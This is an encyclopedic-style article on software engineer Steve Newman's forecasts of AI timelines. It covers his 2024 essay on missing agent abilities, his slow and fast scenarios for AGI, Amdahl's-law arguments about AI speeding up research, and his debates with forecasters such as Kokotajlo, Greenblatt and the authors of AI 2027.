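# Steve Newman's forecasts of AI timelines and the world of 2030

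## Who Steve Newman is and what he forecast in 2024

Steve Newman is a software engineer and company founder in California who writes about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will advance and what will follow. Such forecasts, known in the field as "AI timelines", usually give a year or range of years by which AI will be able to do most of the work that people now do. Well-informed forecasters disagree by decades. Since 2023 Newman has argued for a middle position, that AI will eventually transform the world but human-level systems need several more inventions and will arrive later than the earliest forecast dates.

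Newman wrote his first programs in 1975, according to *About This Blog*. The best known of his eight startups is Writely, which became Google Docs. He says he was technical lead at Google on the company's first transactional database to span several regions. In 2011 he founded the data company Scalyr, which the security firm SentinelOne bought in 2021. He left in early 2023. He is also a fellow of the Roots of Progress Institute, which supports writers on technological progress. In his profile there, *Steve Newman*, he writes that he "fell down the AI rabbit hole" on the day OpenAI announced its language model GPT-4.

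His newsletter began in 2023 as Am I Stronger Yet? and took the name Second Thoughts in 2025. Newman explained the change in *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*, writing that the newsletter would try to reconcile the many contradictory takes that follow each development rather than be first with the news. The essay also announced the institute, a nonprofit think tank that publishes analysis and brings together people from AI companies, government and research who seldom meet. Newman is its chairman and president.

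### The terms he uses

Most of Newman's forecasts concern large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A trained model can use what it learned in training and the text in its context window, which is limited to what it can take in at one time. The original GPT-4 had a window of at most 32,000 tokens, or about 25,000 words. By April 2024, a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, could take in 128,000 tokens.

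Scaling means improving models by making them larger and training them on more data with more computing power. It drove much of the progress up to GPT-4, and a good part of the debate about timelines is over how much more it can improve models.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human direction. The developer Toran Bruce Richards built an early attempt at one, AutoGPT, soon after GPT-4 came out. A user gave it a goal, anything from writing an email to building a business, and the program prompted GPT-4 for the first step and then for each next one. It rarely completed any but simple tasks. It made overcomplicated plans, lost track of what it was doing and kept repeating actions that had failed.

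Newman's April 2024 essay is about language models that predate reasoning models. Developers train reasoning models, by rewarding success, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024.

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (January 2025), Newman defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can take over more than 95% of economic activity from humans at a competitive cost, including jobs that do not exist yet. This is a high bar because it covers physical work and excludes AI that can do a job but costs more than a human worker. It also excludes AI that takes over today's occupations while people move on to new ones. Newman chose the threshold because it is roughly where he expects world-changing effects, good and bad, to begin.

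### Forecasts from 2023

Newman's first forecasts were about a feedback loop in which AI that is good at AI research helps build a better AI, which can build a better one still. In Am I Stronger Yet?'s *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023), he argued that the mathematics doesn't guarantee the runaway growth that some writers expect within weeks. The outcome depends on how much improvement each round of research produces. He gives the example of a manufacturer that spends $5 million on a better process and saves $300,000 a year. The company needs more than 16 years to earn the money back, so the savings are too small to fund faster and faster improvement.

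Newman then roughly estimated how much automation would expand the AI research workforce. Having AI do half of the tasks would be loosely equivalent to doubling the staff, and having it do 90% would be equivalent to a tenfold increase. Once AI did everything, the supply of chips would set the limit, and he guessed that the workforce would be about 100 times larger. But these virtual researchers would still have to wait for computers to test their ideas. Human-written training data would no longer be enough, and the easy discoveries would be gone. He concluded that a runaway loop was unlikely "in the near to mid term", and that progress in generative AI would flatten out well short of superhuman AGI until someone found ways to add memory and iterative exploration. He called his figures very handwavy and noted that he was not close to anyone at the leading laboratories. His doubts about the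 value of coding tools to AI researchers, he said, came from his own experience as an engineer.

A few months later, Newman responded to *AI Timelines*, a dialogue published in November 2023 in which three forecasters gave their median estimates of how long it would be before AI could automate 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI said 4 years, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy said 13, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch said 40. Newman, who comments on the forum LessWrong as snewman, wrote that 4 years was highly unlikely.

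Newman's test was a software project that would take a reasonably skilled engineer a week. Such a project requires long-term memory, to keep track of the design and the reasons for it. It also requires exploratory work, with plans, drafts and revisions, whereas language models had been trained to produce a finished answer in a single pass. Newman thought these problems were unlikely to be solved well, in a form usable in practice, by 2027, but he was not confident in saying the same about 2030.

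Kokotajlo answered that progress on both was already visible, and that the workarounds Newman dismissed as hacks might do well enough after a few years of tinkering. He said that if four years passed without such progress, he would admit to having been totally wrong about something. Newman replied with Hofstadter's law, the programmers' joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for the law. He applied it only to the argument that the ingredients of AGI already existed and needed assembling. He shared Erdil's intuition about forecasts that extend trend lines beyond five years, but had "nothing coherent to add". He had thus given reasons to doubt short timelines, but much less of a case for any particular long one.

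### The April 2024 essay

In April 2024, amid rumours that OpenAI would soon release GPT-5, Newman wrote his fullest forecast up to then, an essay titled *What To Expect When You're Expecting GPT-5*. He sorts opinion about AI into three views. Some people think AI is snake oil and will never do what its sellers promise. Others think it is merely important, another major technology like those that economies have absorbed before. The rest expect it to be transcendent and to fundamentally change human life.

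Newman rejects the snake-oil view and holds that the other two are both right, on different time scales. The core of his moderate position is that AI will be merely important for some years and transcendent after that. He thinks the change will come with robust agents, because people still have to do the work themselves when a system only answers questions.

A popular explanation for why agents failed in 2024 was that they were unreliable. Suppose a task has 30 steps, an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single error ruins the result. The agent's chance of success is 0.95^30, or about 21%. At 99% per step, it rises to 74%. If reliability were the only problem, laboratories could solve it by continuing what they were already doing, since each new model makes fewer mistakes than the last.

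Newman disagreed with this diagnosis. He thought the models' error rate was a result of their lacking abilities that long tasks require. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and can't be fixed, which is a poor fit for real work. People often make mistakes during long projects, but they finish because they notice and correct them. AutoGPT, by contrast, would try the same failed action again and again, which independent random errors don't explain.

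The essay names four abilities that would need "fundamental advances", and Newman listed them again in Second Thoughts' *GPT-5* (2025). His other writing of 2023 and 2024 fills in what he had in mind:

- memory: a language model has no built-in way to keep new information once it drops out of the context window, while a person at work lays down new memories all day;
- exploration: serious work proceeds by trying an approach, looking at the result and revising, and models had learned mainly from finished products;
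- creative insight: Newman had remarked in 2023 on how little substantial creative work had come out of language models, though he later called this ability hard to evaluate;
- robust reasoning: a model has to cope with messy situations as well as tidy problems, and he doubted that skill at the tidy ones would carry over.

Newman did not think scaling would supply these. Language models had improved so quickly, he argued, because the internet holds a vast amount of text, but it holds no comparable record of people managing their memory over a month-long project, or of the false starts behind a finished program. A larger model trained on more of the same text would get better at what that text shows. He thought observers were overgeneralising from tasks a person could do more or less by intuition, in one go, to everything people do.

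Readers disputed two of these points in the discussion under the essay at Second Thoughts. One suggested that a model could form long-term memories through fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on the day's work, much as sleep consolidates memory in people. Newman replied that people form memories continuously, and that he knew of no practical proposal for retraining a model on everything that passes through it.

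The same reader expected training on mathematics and programming to produce better reasoning and planning in general. Newman agreed that this was a critical question but guessed that it would not. If the training worked, he thought, it would be because answers in those fields are comparatively easy to check, so the skill would not extend to a job like running a marketing campaign. He had won two silver medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a schoolboy, but in the 2023 exchange he recalled that at that age he had no idea how to plan a project or organise a large program.

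Newman's forecast depends more on that bet than on anything else in the essay. Longer context windows can substitute for some memory, and better tools for some exploration. But if practice on checkable problems does teach a model to handle uncheckable ones, laboratories can work around the missing data, and the wait Newman predicted becomes much shorter.

### The forecast itself

Newman estimated that robust agents, at or above human level, were at least 5 years away and probably 10 to 40. Counted from April 2024, that means 2029 at the earliest and probably between 2034 and 2064. He did not give a percentage for "probably". The range is wide enough to include most possible futures, and the first part of the forecast that events can test is the earliest date, 2029.

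The lower end of the range follows from Newman's engineering argument that new techniques are necessary and that people need years to find them, refine them and turn them into products. The upper end of 40 years is a guess, because nobody had yet done the research and a list of missing abilities can't show how long it will take. The milestone also differs a little from those in his other forecasts. A robust agent need not be cheap enough to replace 95% of the economy, so AGI by Newman's later definition could come some time after it.

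For GPT-5 itself he had more modest and more checkable expectations:

- language models would go on producing impressive results for at least a few more years;
- those results would not go very far towards general-purpose agents in the real world;
- the thing to ask about GPT-5 was whether it represented meaningful progress towards such agents;
- two developments deserved watching, training aimed specifically at agents' tasks and improved memory;
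- new weaknesses would come to light that nobody could see yet, because no model had been good enough to run into them.

Newman told a reader that he expected improvement on hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, but had no clear idea what would make them rare enough.

Newman also said that if robust agents advanced rapidly, contrary to his prediction, people should treat it as a "blazing red alert" that transcendent AI was coming fast, and that drastic action to prepare for it or slow it down would probably be necessary. This warning makes the forecast more useful than its wide range suggests, because readers know which development should make them stop trusting it.

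### Between three years and thirty

A year later the experts disagreed as much as before. In the institute's founding essay, Newman compared two forecasts. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario whose authors include Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, projected artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in as little as three years. At almost the same time, two researchers from Epoch AI appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in an episode titled "AGI is Still 30 Years Away". Newman considered the two pairs equally qualified and both sources among the best available. He wrote that he had spent 40 years in technology and followed the subject daily, but still did not understand how the two projections related to each other.

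The gap between the forecasts is even wider than the difference between the two numbers, because superintelligence is a later milestone than AGI. *AI 2027* therefore puts AGI at most three years away, while the Epoch researchers put it 30 years away.

Newman's tone was centrist, but the dates he forecast in 2024 were much closer to Epoch's than to those in *AI 2027*. Three years from the spring of 2025 is 2028, which is before his earliest date for robust agents, while thirty years is 2055, well inside the range he thought probable. He agreed with *AI 2027* that AI would eventually be transcendent and that its arrival in the 2020s would be dangerous. In 2023 he had told Kokotajlo that any scenario with AGI in that decade was "very scary".

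In the founding essay, he proposed bringing the disagreeing experts together and publishing what they turned out to disagree about, rather than looking for a middle position. He had already tried something similar on his own in *Are we on the brink of AGI?* (Newman, 2025), which described one slow and one fast path to AGI and listed signs that would show which one the world was on.

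## His slow and fast scenarios, and what 2030 looks like in each

Newman published *Are we on the brink of AGI?* on January 6, 2025, and posted it on LessWrong as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* OpenAI had just announced o3, the successor to o1, with surprisingly high scores in mathematics and programming, and many people were saying that AGI was only a few years away. Newman thought that nobody really knew, so he described both a slow scenario and a fast one.

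Newman's slow scenario is the slowest he could make a good case for, leaving aside wars, other catastrophes and a deliberate pause. His fast scenario is the fastest he could describe "with a straight face". The two scenarios are the edges of a range, not predictions, and he gave no probability for either.

### The slow scenario

In the slow scenario, scaling slows because good training data is harder to find and the cost of larger models is harder to justify. The new generation of models in 2025 or 2026 has more knowledge than GPT-4 but is a smaller step up than GPT-4 was from GPT-3. Reasoning models keep setting records, but only on encapsulated tasks, which come with all their inputs and have an answer that can be marked right or wrong.

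Problems that take a person more than a few hours turn out to be especially hard for AI models. These problems involve too many possible steps to explore without judgement, and nobody knows how to train judgement into a model. Models also lack good access to what Newman calls "knowledge in the world", such as the information scattered through a company's files.

In Newman's slow scenario, the industry declares 2025 the Year of the Agent, but the results are mostly poor. Agents fail to find the information they need, struggle to move from one subtask to the next, and fall for scams. Newman compares this with the "Year of the LAN" (the local office network), which pundits kept announcing through most of the 1980s and early 1990s. In this scenario, they are still announcing the Year of the Agent well past 2030. Better agents depend on breakthroughs, meaning new techniques as important as reasoning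 models or the transformer, the network design behind all large language models. Such breakthroughs come only once every few years.

Meanwhile, people learn to separate out self-contained pieces of their work and hand them to AI. Some make fortunes, but adoption is as uneven as it was in the early years of the internet, and investors may pull back for a while. By 2035, when the projection ends, AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone. It has disrupted some large companies and job markets, but society is organized much as before and still has time to make sure AI turns out well.

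Most of this follows from the premise that reasoning models improve only at encapsulated tasks, and Newman's evidence for that premise was thin. Julius Simonelli, who read a draft, asked how Newman could know that o1 was no better at other tasks when results on those tasks are so hard to measure. Newman answered that he was relying on general impressions, OpenAI's emphasis on mathematics, science and coding, and a vague memory of some benchmarks. He also cited a counterexample from the writer Dean Ball, who had found an early version of o1 better than any other general model at creative legal reasoning.

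### Why a thousandfold gain can still be less than double

AI speeds up the laboratories' own research only about twofold in the slow scenario. Newman's reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If AI can help with a share p of a job and makes that share s times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

In his example AI can help with half of the job. Suppose the job takes ten hours. With a tenfold gain, the five hours that AI can help with shrink to half an hour and the other five stay as they were, so the job takes 5.5 hours and goes 1.8 times faster. With a thousandfold gain it takes five hours and 18 seconds, which is still slightly less than twice as fast. A larger share makes much more difference than a faster AI:

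| Share of the job AI can help with | Overall gain if AI is 10 times faster | Overall gain if AI is 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | just under 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Newman later used the same law to argue against *AI 2027*. He supposed that AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and that AI can't speed up ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so he argued that research can go at most 100 times faster, but *AI 2027* has it going 250 times faster at one stage. He granted that doing one activity very well, such as choosing which experiments to run, could partly make up for slowness in another.

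### The fast scenario

In the fast scenario, computing power takes the place of both data and talent. Synthetic (machine-generated) data works well for training, so a laboratory with enough chips can make all the data it needs. AI tools also speed up the engineers who build the systems for generating data and training models. Their gains compound, because this engineering is some of the easiest work for AI to take over. Progress no longer depends on ever larger models, so companies can build smaller data centres wherever there is electricity instead of a single gigantic one.

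Newman expects an "awkward intermediate period" in which AI is far better than people at self-contained math and coding problems but still poor at other parts of AI research, such as setting an agenda. Human creativity remains a bottleneck, but AI does most of the work of designing, running and evaluating experiments, and laboratories run so many that they make discoveries by luck.

Several breakthroughs are also necessary. One would probably give models access to knowledge in the world and let them keep notes and to-do lists. Another is continuous learning, or picking up skills and knowledge on the job. A system might get better at selling a product over 500 sales pitches, or make progress on a hard problem after working on it for a few days. Continuous learning would also remove something that slows self-improvement. At the end of 2024, ChatGPT's models had no built-in knowledge of anything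 published after October 2023, including the latest AI research techniques.

The fast scenario also requires a way to apply language models to messy problems that can't be separated from their context. Newman had "no clear idea" how that could happen quickly, so he assumed it. Under these assumptions, agents have mixed success in 2025, and 2026 really is the Year of the Agent, with wide adoption at home and at work. Over the following years, AI spreads rapidly into more kinds of work, including its own development.

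### Why not before the end of 2028

Newman struggled to say when the fast scenario would reach AGI, but he did derive a minimum:

1. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and rumour had o3 coming out in January 2025, which is 22 months later.
2. Those 22 months brought arguably one major breakthrough, the training method behind reasoning models.
3. AGI needs several more breakthroughs at the very least.
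4. It should therefore take at least twice as long again, or 44 months.

Forty-four months from January 2025 is September 2028. Newman thought larger budgets and help from AI might speed up progress, while scarcer data and more complicated systems might slow it. He concluded that AGI before the end of 2028 was hard to imagine.

Two is a low number for "several" breakthroughs. At the same rate, three would take until July 2030 and four until May 2032. He also wrote that AGI within three or four years would probably require at least one breakthrough a year, which is nearly twice the rate he had just measured. So even his earliest date holds only if few breakthroughs are needed or they start to come faster.

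The weakest part of Newman's argument is the rate of breakthroughs, which he estimated from a single event and then treated as steady. If breakthroughs instead arrive at random, once every 22 months on average, the average wait for two is still 44 months, but the chance of at least two within two years is about 30%, and the chance of at least three is about 10%. Laboratories can also work on continuous learning and messy problems at the same time. However, a new technique isn't AGI until developers turn it into systems that can do most jobs cheaply, which takes time. The end of 2028 is a reasonable guess at an early date for AGI, but the arithmetic doesn't rule out an earlier one.

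Newman allowed for this. He thought AGI could come before the end of 2028 if more or less all of three things happened:

- several major, unanticipated breakthroughs arrive within about two years, preferably in continuous learning, messy real-world tasks and long-range planning;
- small improvements in training cross thresholds and suddenly produce large gains in planning, resistance to trickery and other key abilities;
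- algorithms keep getting more efficient so rapidly that companies can deploy advanced AI on a massive scale, even though chip production can grow only so fast.

On LessWrong, Kokotajlo thought breakthroughs of this size came at least every five years, arguably more often, and asked why the slow scenario's problems should then last beyond 2035. Another commenter listed seven from the previous ten years, starting with a 2015 technique for training deeper networks. That is one every 17 months, close to Newman's estimate of one every 22 months. Newman replied that he wouldn't defend his "vague characterization" of breakthroughs or his estimates of how many AGI needs and how often they occur. He hoped someone better qualified would do the analysis. He wanted people to talk less about benchmark scores and more about which abilities AI still lacked.

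### Nine signs to watch

He had been working on that problem since 2023, when he wrote *Toward Better AI Milestones* for Second Thoughts. He argued that people keep replacing the question they care about with one that is easier to score, which then turns out to be unexpectedly easy for a machine. GPT-4, for example, passed the bar exam without the memory or reliable reasoning that a practising lawyer needs. Newman wanted milestones that consist of real work with economic value, such as fixing the listed problems in open-source software or completing a programming project that takes a skilled person a given number of hours.

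Milestones based on open software problems have their own flaw, which Newman called self-pollution. Once AI can fix a certain kind of problem, people use it to fix them all. The problems that remain open are the ones AI can't handle, so its score on them stays near zero however much it improves. Only two of the milestones he proposed seemed to him to meet every requirement: acing the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house.

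The January 2025 indicators mostly ask what people are using AI for. On a fast path to AGI, Newman expected the public to be able to see nine things:

1. Reasoning models keep improving, and not just a little. o3 consistently impresses the people who use it, at least one more major step follows in 2025, and the training methods extend to tasks without clear right answers.
2. AI breaks out of the chat window. It can draft a marketing campaign, for example, after searching a company's files for the product details, the brand guidelines and the results of past campaigns.
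3. AI makes fewer silly mistakes and is harder to fool on purpose.
4. Agents come into widespread use in open environments such as the public internet. They can hold to a plan and adapt it over periods that grow to several hours and look likely to reach months.
5. People give AI longer and longer tasks and find the results worth the wait and the cost.
6. AI spreads beyond early adopters, because it can adapt itself to a job as a new employee would.
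7. Scaling doesn't stall entirely. Preferably by the end of 2025, someone releases a larger model that improves on many fronts at once.
8. Capital spending on data centres continues to grow geometrically.
9. Unexpected breakthroughs emerge, at least one a year, on a par with reasoning models.

He also wrote that if AGI was a few years away, there should be major progress on many of the nine in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. Slow and unreliable progress on several would be strong evidence that AGI was not close. He allowed that AI's speed and breadth of knowledge might make up for one or two weaknesses, and that regulation or entrenched interests could delay adoption without slowing progress towards AGI.

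The deadline makes the forecast much easier to check than the 10-to-40-year range of 2024. But Newman set few thresholds, so people could disagree about whether adoption is "widespread" or whether a task is long enough. The fourth, fifth and sixth indicators also overlap, since a good agent would satisfy all three. He left out the sign he considered most important, how much AI is speeding up AI research, because he doubted anyone outside the leading laboratories could see it.

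### Could AI multiply research labour tenfold?

The longest argument on LessWrong was about that missing sign. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked Newman to imagine AI that does most of a research engineer's job and makes an AI company's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times faster. Greenblatt put the chance of this by January 2027 at about 20%, and thought scaling up existing methods could well be enough to achieve it. If so, rapid progress towards AGI might begin without the breakthroughs Newman was waiting for.

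A commenter called Thane replied that AI research was limited by chips and senior researchers' judgement rather than engineers' time. He said the laboratories' chips were already busy around the clock, so faster engineers would have nothing to run their extra experiments on. Senior researchers also had to judge which ideas to pursue, since a technique that works in a small model often fails in a large one. If engineers' time were the limit, rich companies would already have hired more engineers. Thane thought AI might double the researchers' output at most.

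Greenblatt answered that the claim was about labour. Algorithms improve through both labour and computing power, so ten times the labour needn't mean ten times the progress. Greenblatt thought that most of this labour was engineering and that AI engineers would be affordable. Fifty copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each working a quarter of the time, would cost about $400,000 a year, comparable to a salary. Another commenter calculated that if employees spend half their time waiting for computing power, making them ten times faster the rest of the time raises their output to about 1.8 times its previous level, the same figure as in Newman's example. Greenblatt accepted this but expected companies to reorganise the work so that people waited less.

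Newman warned that he had never worked in an AI laboratory. As in his 2023 estimate, a tenfold gain would require AI to do at least 90% of researchers' work, and he argued that the last of that work would include tasks that depend on taste and unwritten knowledge. He suspected that a surprising amount of work would need something close to AGI. Experts who no longer did any routine work might also lose the experience that had led to their best ideas. As in 2024, he didn't think scaling alone could supply the missing abilities.

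If the tenfold gain arrived by January 2027, Newman would conclude that something close to AGI had arrived too, and would raise his estimate for AGI by 2030. If the AI behind the gain was still far from AGI, he would be "very confused" and would probably shorten his timelines.

Greenblatt then found a gap in the argument from Amdahl's law, which assumes that the mix of work stays the same. For example, researchers might divide their time equally between two equally good lines of research, one that AI speeds up 30 times and one that it doesn't speed up at all. If they keep that split, the overall gain is less than twofold. But if either line can substitute for the other, they can drop the second and gain far more, perhaps over tenfold. Newman agreed that such a shift would have some effect.

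He was less impressed by the suggestion that cheap, fast AI workers could act like a crowd of junior employees. Managing junior developers had sometimes taken him longer than doing the job himself, and he doubted that any team he had led as sole technical lead was more than about five times as productive as he was alone. Greenblatt pointed out that a company could train one AI worker for a month and then copy it. Newman admitted that his experience might not carry over, because he had built software that others had to maintain for years, whereas researchers can throw away the code from a failed experiment.

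The two never settled how much of a researcher's job requires judgement, and neither had measurements. Greenblatt was not arguing for the very shortest timelines. Later that year, when Redwood Research published *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt (2025) said Anthropic's prediction was unlikely to come true.

### The world of 2030

The January 2025 essay doesn't describe 2030 separately, but its dates imply what the year would look like. In the slow scenario, 2030 is the halfway point of an undramatic decade. Agents still disappoint, people still cut their work into pieces that AI can handle, and AI research goes about twice as fast as it would without AI.

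In Newman's fast scenario, AGI arrives at the end of 2028 at the earliest. If it arrived then, AI could do nearly all work at a competitive price by the start of 2030, a year later. Many employers might not be using it yet, because Newman thought inertia and regulation could hold back the wider economy until AI was radically superhuman. In a somewhat later version of the fast scenario, AGI would not yet exist in 2030.

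When a LessWrong reader later asked how his view had changed, Newman replied that the world was closer to the fast scenario than to the slow one, though not the "full-on" version. He said it was in the awkward intermediate period, and he still found models brittle and lacking in taste and high-level judgement.

Newman's most specific statements about the years to 2030 are in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, from the second quarter of 2026. The world's AI computing capacity was then doubling every seven months, a pace that would increase it more than 200-fold by the end of 2030, but Newman did not expect that pace to last. He cited the conventional view that by 2030 AI will use most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing capacity, so it can no longer grow by taking capacity from other products. Memory chips might run short sooner. One analyst expected AI to use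 more than half of the world's memory production in 2026 and 69% in 2027.

This limit on chip production is behind his third condition for early AGI. Newman thought the shortage might slow progress but would not stop it, because companies were building new factories and better algorithms kept getting more out of each chip. He also wrote that AI seemed to be starting to speed up its own development in 2026, which might make up for the lost growth in computing power.

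For at least the next few years, he expected a world of AI haves and have-nots, in which people and companies with money use smarter agents for more tasks. China would be at a major disadvantage as long as American export controls on chips held. He named three developments that could overturn this forecast: robots that broadly automate physical labour, automated AI research that leads to an intelligence explosion, and an outside shock, such as an American ban on data centres or a conflict that disrupts chip production in Taiwan.

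## Long tasks, learning on the job, and how coding agents changed his view

In April 2024, Newman listed four abilities that AI lacked, but by August 2025 he was less sure of the list. In Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, he wrote that current AI was not AGI but that he didn't know why. He still suspected that it lacked memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight, but he called all of these debatable, since ChatGPT by then had a form of memory. He drafted the essay shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, and the release gave him no reason to change it.

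### Learning from few examples

Sample efficiency is the ability to learn something from few examples. Newman's main example is driving. A teenager learns in less than 100 hours, but Waymo's robotaxis had logged millions of hours and were still progressing toward driving on motorways and in snow. He thinks evolution explains the difference. He roughly estimates that the human brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of decisions that evolution has tested, far more than the number reflected in a language model's design.

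A reader answered that learning to drive takes about fifteen years, because nobody would put an infant behind the wheel. This weakens the comparison, since a teenager already knows a lot about roads and people. Waymo's progress weakens it further. In April 2026, on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall, w/ Steve Newman, creator of The Curve*, Newman said that Waymo had arrived and was clearly safer than human drivers, though it still didn't serve the public in snow. A slow learner can become good at a task if someone collects enough data, so slow learning matters more in jobs that offer only a few examples of each new thing.

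Newman doubted some people's claim that language models learn quickly from examples in their context window. His reason was that models struggled with the newer ARC-AGI puzzles, which show a few worked examples and ask the solver to apply the same rule to a new case. He suspected that examples remind a model of ideas from its training but don't teach it new ones. He conceded that models also have little experience with the puzzles' pixelated images.

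He saw a similar pattern in mathematics. Models seemed to solve very hard problems by knowing an obscure theorem or grinding out a long answer, and rarely by finding an elegant one. He suspected that solving them with real insight was more than a short step away, but admitted this "could be cope".

Newman argued that continuous learning depends on sample efficiency. Developers train a leading model on tens of trillions of tokens, far more than any single project supplies. He wrote that current models do everything "in their first hour on the job." Developers freeze a model after training, so it begins every task like a new employee who doesn't know where anything is or whom to ask.

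He considered two ways around this:

- **A longer context window.** A model could keep the whole history of a project in view. But longer windows are expensive, and Newman thought models had nothing like a person's ability to set memories aside and bring them back when they matter.
- **Apprenticeship.** Copies of a model could learn every job separately, and the developer could then merge what they learned into one model. Newman wasn't sure that the changes in an accountant's network and a therapist's would fit together. The developer would also have to keep clients' private details out of the merged model.

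One reader objected that the essay treated differences of degree as barriers. The reader wrote that models could already learn continuously and consolidate memories, though badly, and that the methods were improving. Newman agreed that he hadn't supported his claims and called the essay "a vibes piece". He still suspected that some of the improvement was like climbing a ladder to get closer to the moon.

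### Why month-long tasks may stay hard

A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best-known version, from the research organisation METR, uses software tasks and a 50% success rate. When Newman wrote, that horizon had doubled about every seven months for more than five years, from around three seconds to around two hours. He had suggested a similar measure in 2023, writing as snewman, when he and Kokotajlo discussed a bet. It was the length of real-world coding task at which an AI could complete 80% of the tasks on its own.

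A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 6.4 doublings from two hours. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach month-long tasks in spring 2029. Newman noted that the doubling time might recently have fallen to four months, though the data were too limited to be sure. At that rate, the date would be autumn 2027.

Some forecasters expect the doublings to come faster as tasks get longer. They argue that a one-minute task and a two-minute task may call for different skills, but anyone who can run a one-month project is more or less ready for a two-month one. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from seven months, the waiting times would be 7, 6.3, 5.7 months and so on, and their total would always stay below 70 months. The horizon would then grow without limit by the middle of 2031, which would not happen by any date if the doubling time stayed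 constant.

Newman didn't share the intuition. Before a two-month project, he might spend two weeks building prototypes of several approaches or take a course in a new technique, and neither would make sense if he had only one month. He therefore thought that longer projects continue to require new high-level skills. He also pointed out that going from one month to two adds a month of work, while going from one minute to two adds only a minute. He didn't expect doublings to get harder, but he saw no clear reason for them to get easier.

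He had two further reasons to think long tasks would be difficult, the first of which concerns training. Developers have a model attempt a practice task and then adjust the model according to whether it succeeded, so each attempt yields roughly one bit of information. That is enough when tasks take minutes, but for the same amount of work, five-minute tasks yield about 2,000 times as many bits as month-long ones. Laboratories can run many attempts at once, and an AI may finish a month of human work much sooner than a person would, so the cost of the attempts is as much of a problem as the wait.

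The other reason is that a large project doesn't split cleanly into parts. When Newman finishes one piece of a program, he also gains a better understanding of the problem, a trick for testing the code, or a small doubt that, together with twenty others, eventually makes him rethink the design. If a separate agent does each piece and then loses its memory, none of this carries over to the rest of the project.

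Newman also acknowledged that his conclusion could be wrong, because evolution may not have made people especially good at managing month-long projects. In that case, AI could overtake them as it did at chess.

### The exchange with the authors of *AI 2027*

Newman had argued about much of this on LessWrong earlier in 2025, after he published *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He called *AI 2027* the best-researched argument for short timelines and said his own were substantially longer. Its forecasters first estimated how long each stage of progress would take if people did all the research with no help from AI and no growth in computing power. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work. The last column below shows how long each stage would last if the speed-up stayed where it was at the start of the stage:

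| Stage | Time without AI's help (median) | Speed-up at the start | Resulting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 times | 8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 times | 9 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 times | 5 months |

That fits about 117 years of research into less than two. The forecast is faster still, because the speed-up grows during each stage.

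Newman's main objection was that, by Amdahl's law, the work AI can't speed up limits the overall gain. AI development includes collecting data, designing tests, managing training runs and consulting experts in fields such as law, and he expected some of this to be hard to automate. He also thought the forecast relied too much on tidy coding benchmarks, and he applied Hofstadter's law to it, as he had done with Kokotajlo's forecast in 2023.

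Greenblatt replied that Newman had misread the milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" in *AI 2027* is better than people at any task that would otherwise hold up the research, which Greenblatt takes to mean basically everything except vision. Once such a system exists, no slow human step remains. Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone.

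But the broader definition also makes the milestones harder to reach, and Newman said he might raise his estimate of how long that would take. Lifland unintentionally gave him some support by pointing out that a coding task that takes a person months has few intermediate results a computer can check, so training an AI on it is much like training it on vaguer work. Lifland concluded that AI would automate coding and the fuzzier skills at about the same time, although people often expect coding to come first because a computer can check whether a program works. Newman inferred that a superhuman coder must be close to AGI, and that developers would have to build it without a superhuman coder's help. *AI 2027*'s supporting research gave three overall forecasts for a superhuman coder, with medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033.

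One of *AI 2027*'s authors agreed that a forecast built like a project plan probably needs some correction for optimism. But a reason to correct in the other direction came up in the same discussion. In three years, one author's median date for AGI had moved from around 2060 to more like 2031 because AI kept beating expectations. Newman called this valid evidence against applying Hofstadter's law. He also suggested that recent progress had revealed how much detail lay between current models and AGI, and so how far away AGI was, though he admitted that this was only an intuition.

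A commenter tried to shift Newman's intuition about very large speed-ups by asking him to imagine an AI company with 300 mediocre researchers who think and write code 100 times more slowly than normal. The commenter argued that this company would surely make much less progress than OpenAI with the same computers, so far better and faster researchers should make much more. Newman answered that improving a model might involve activities other than thinking about algorithms, writing code and analysing data. He couldn't say what those activities were, so he asked for someone to write a full account of how companies build new models.

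By the end of the exchange, he had replaced the objection from Amdahl's law with two open questions. One was how fast AI would improve at messy tasks whose results are hard to check. The other was whether AI researchers could deliver such speed-ups with limited computing power, data and human expertise.

### Teams that improve their own tools

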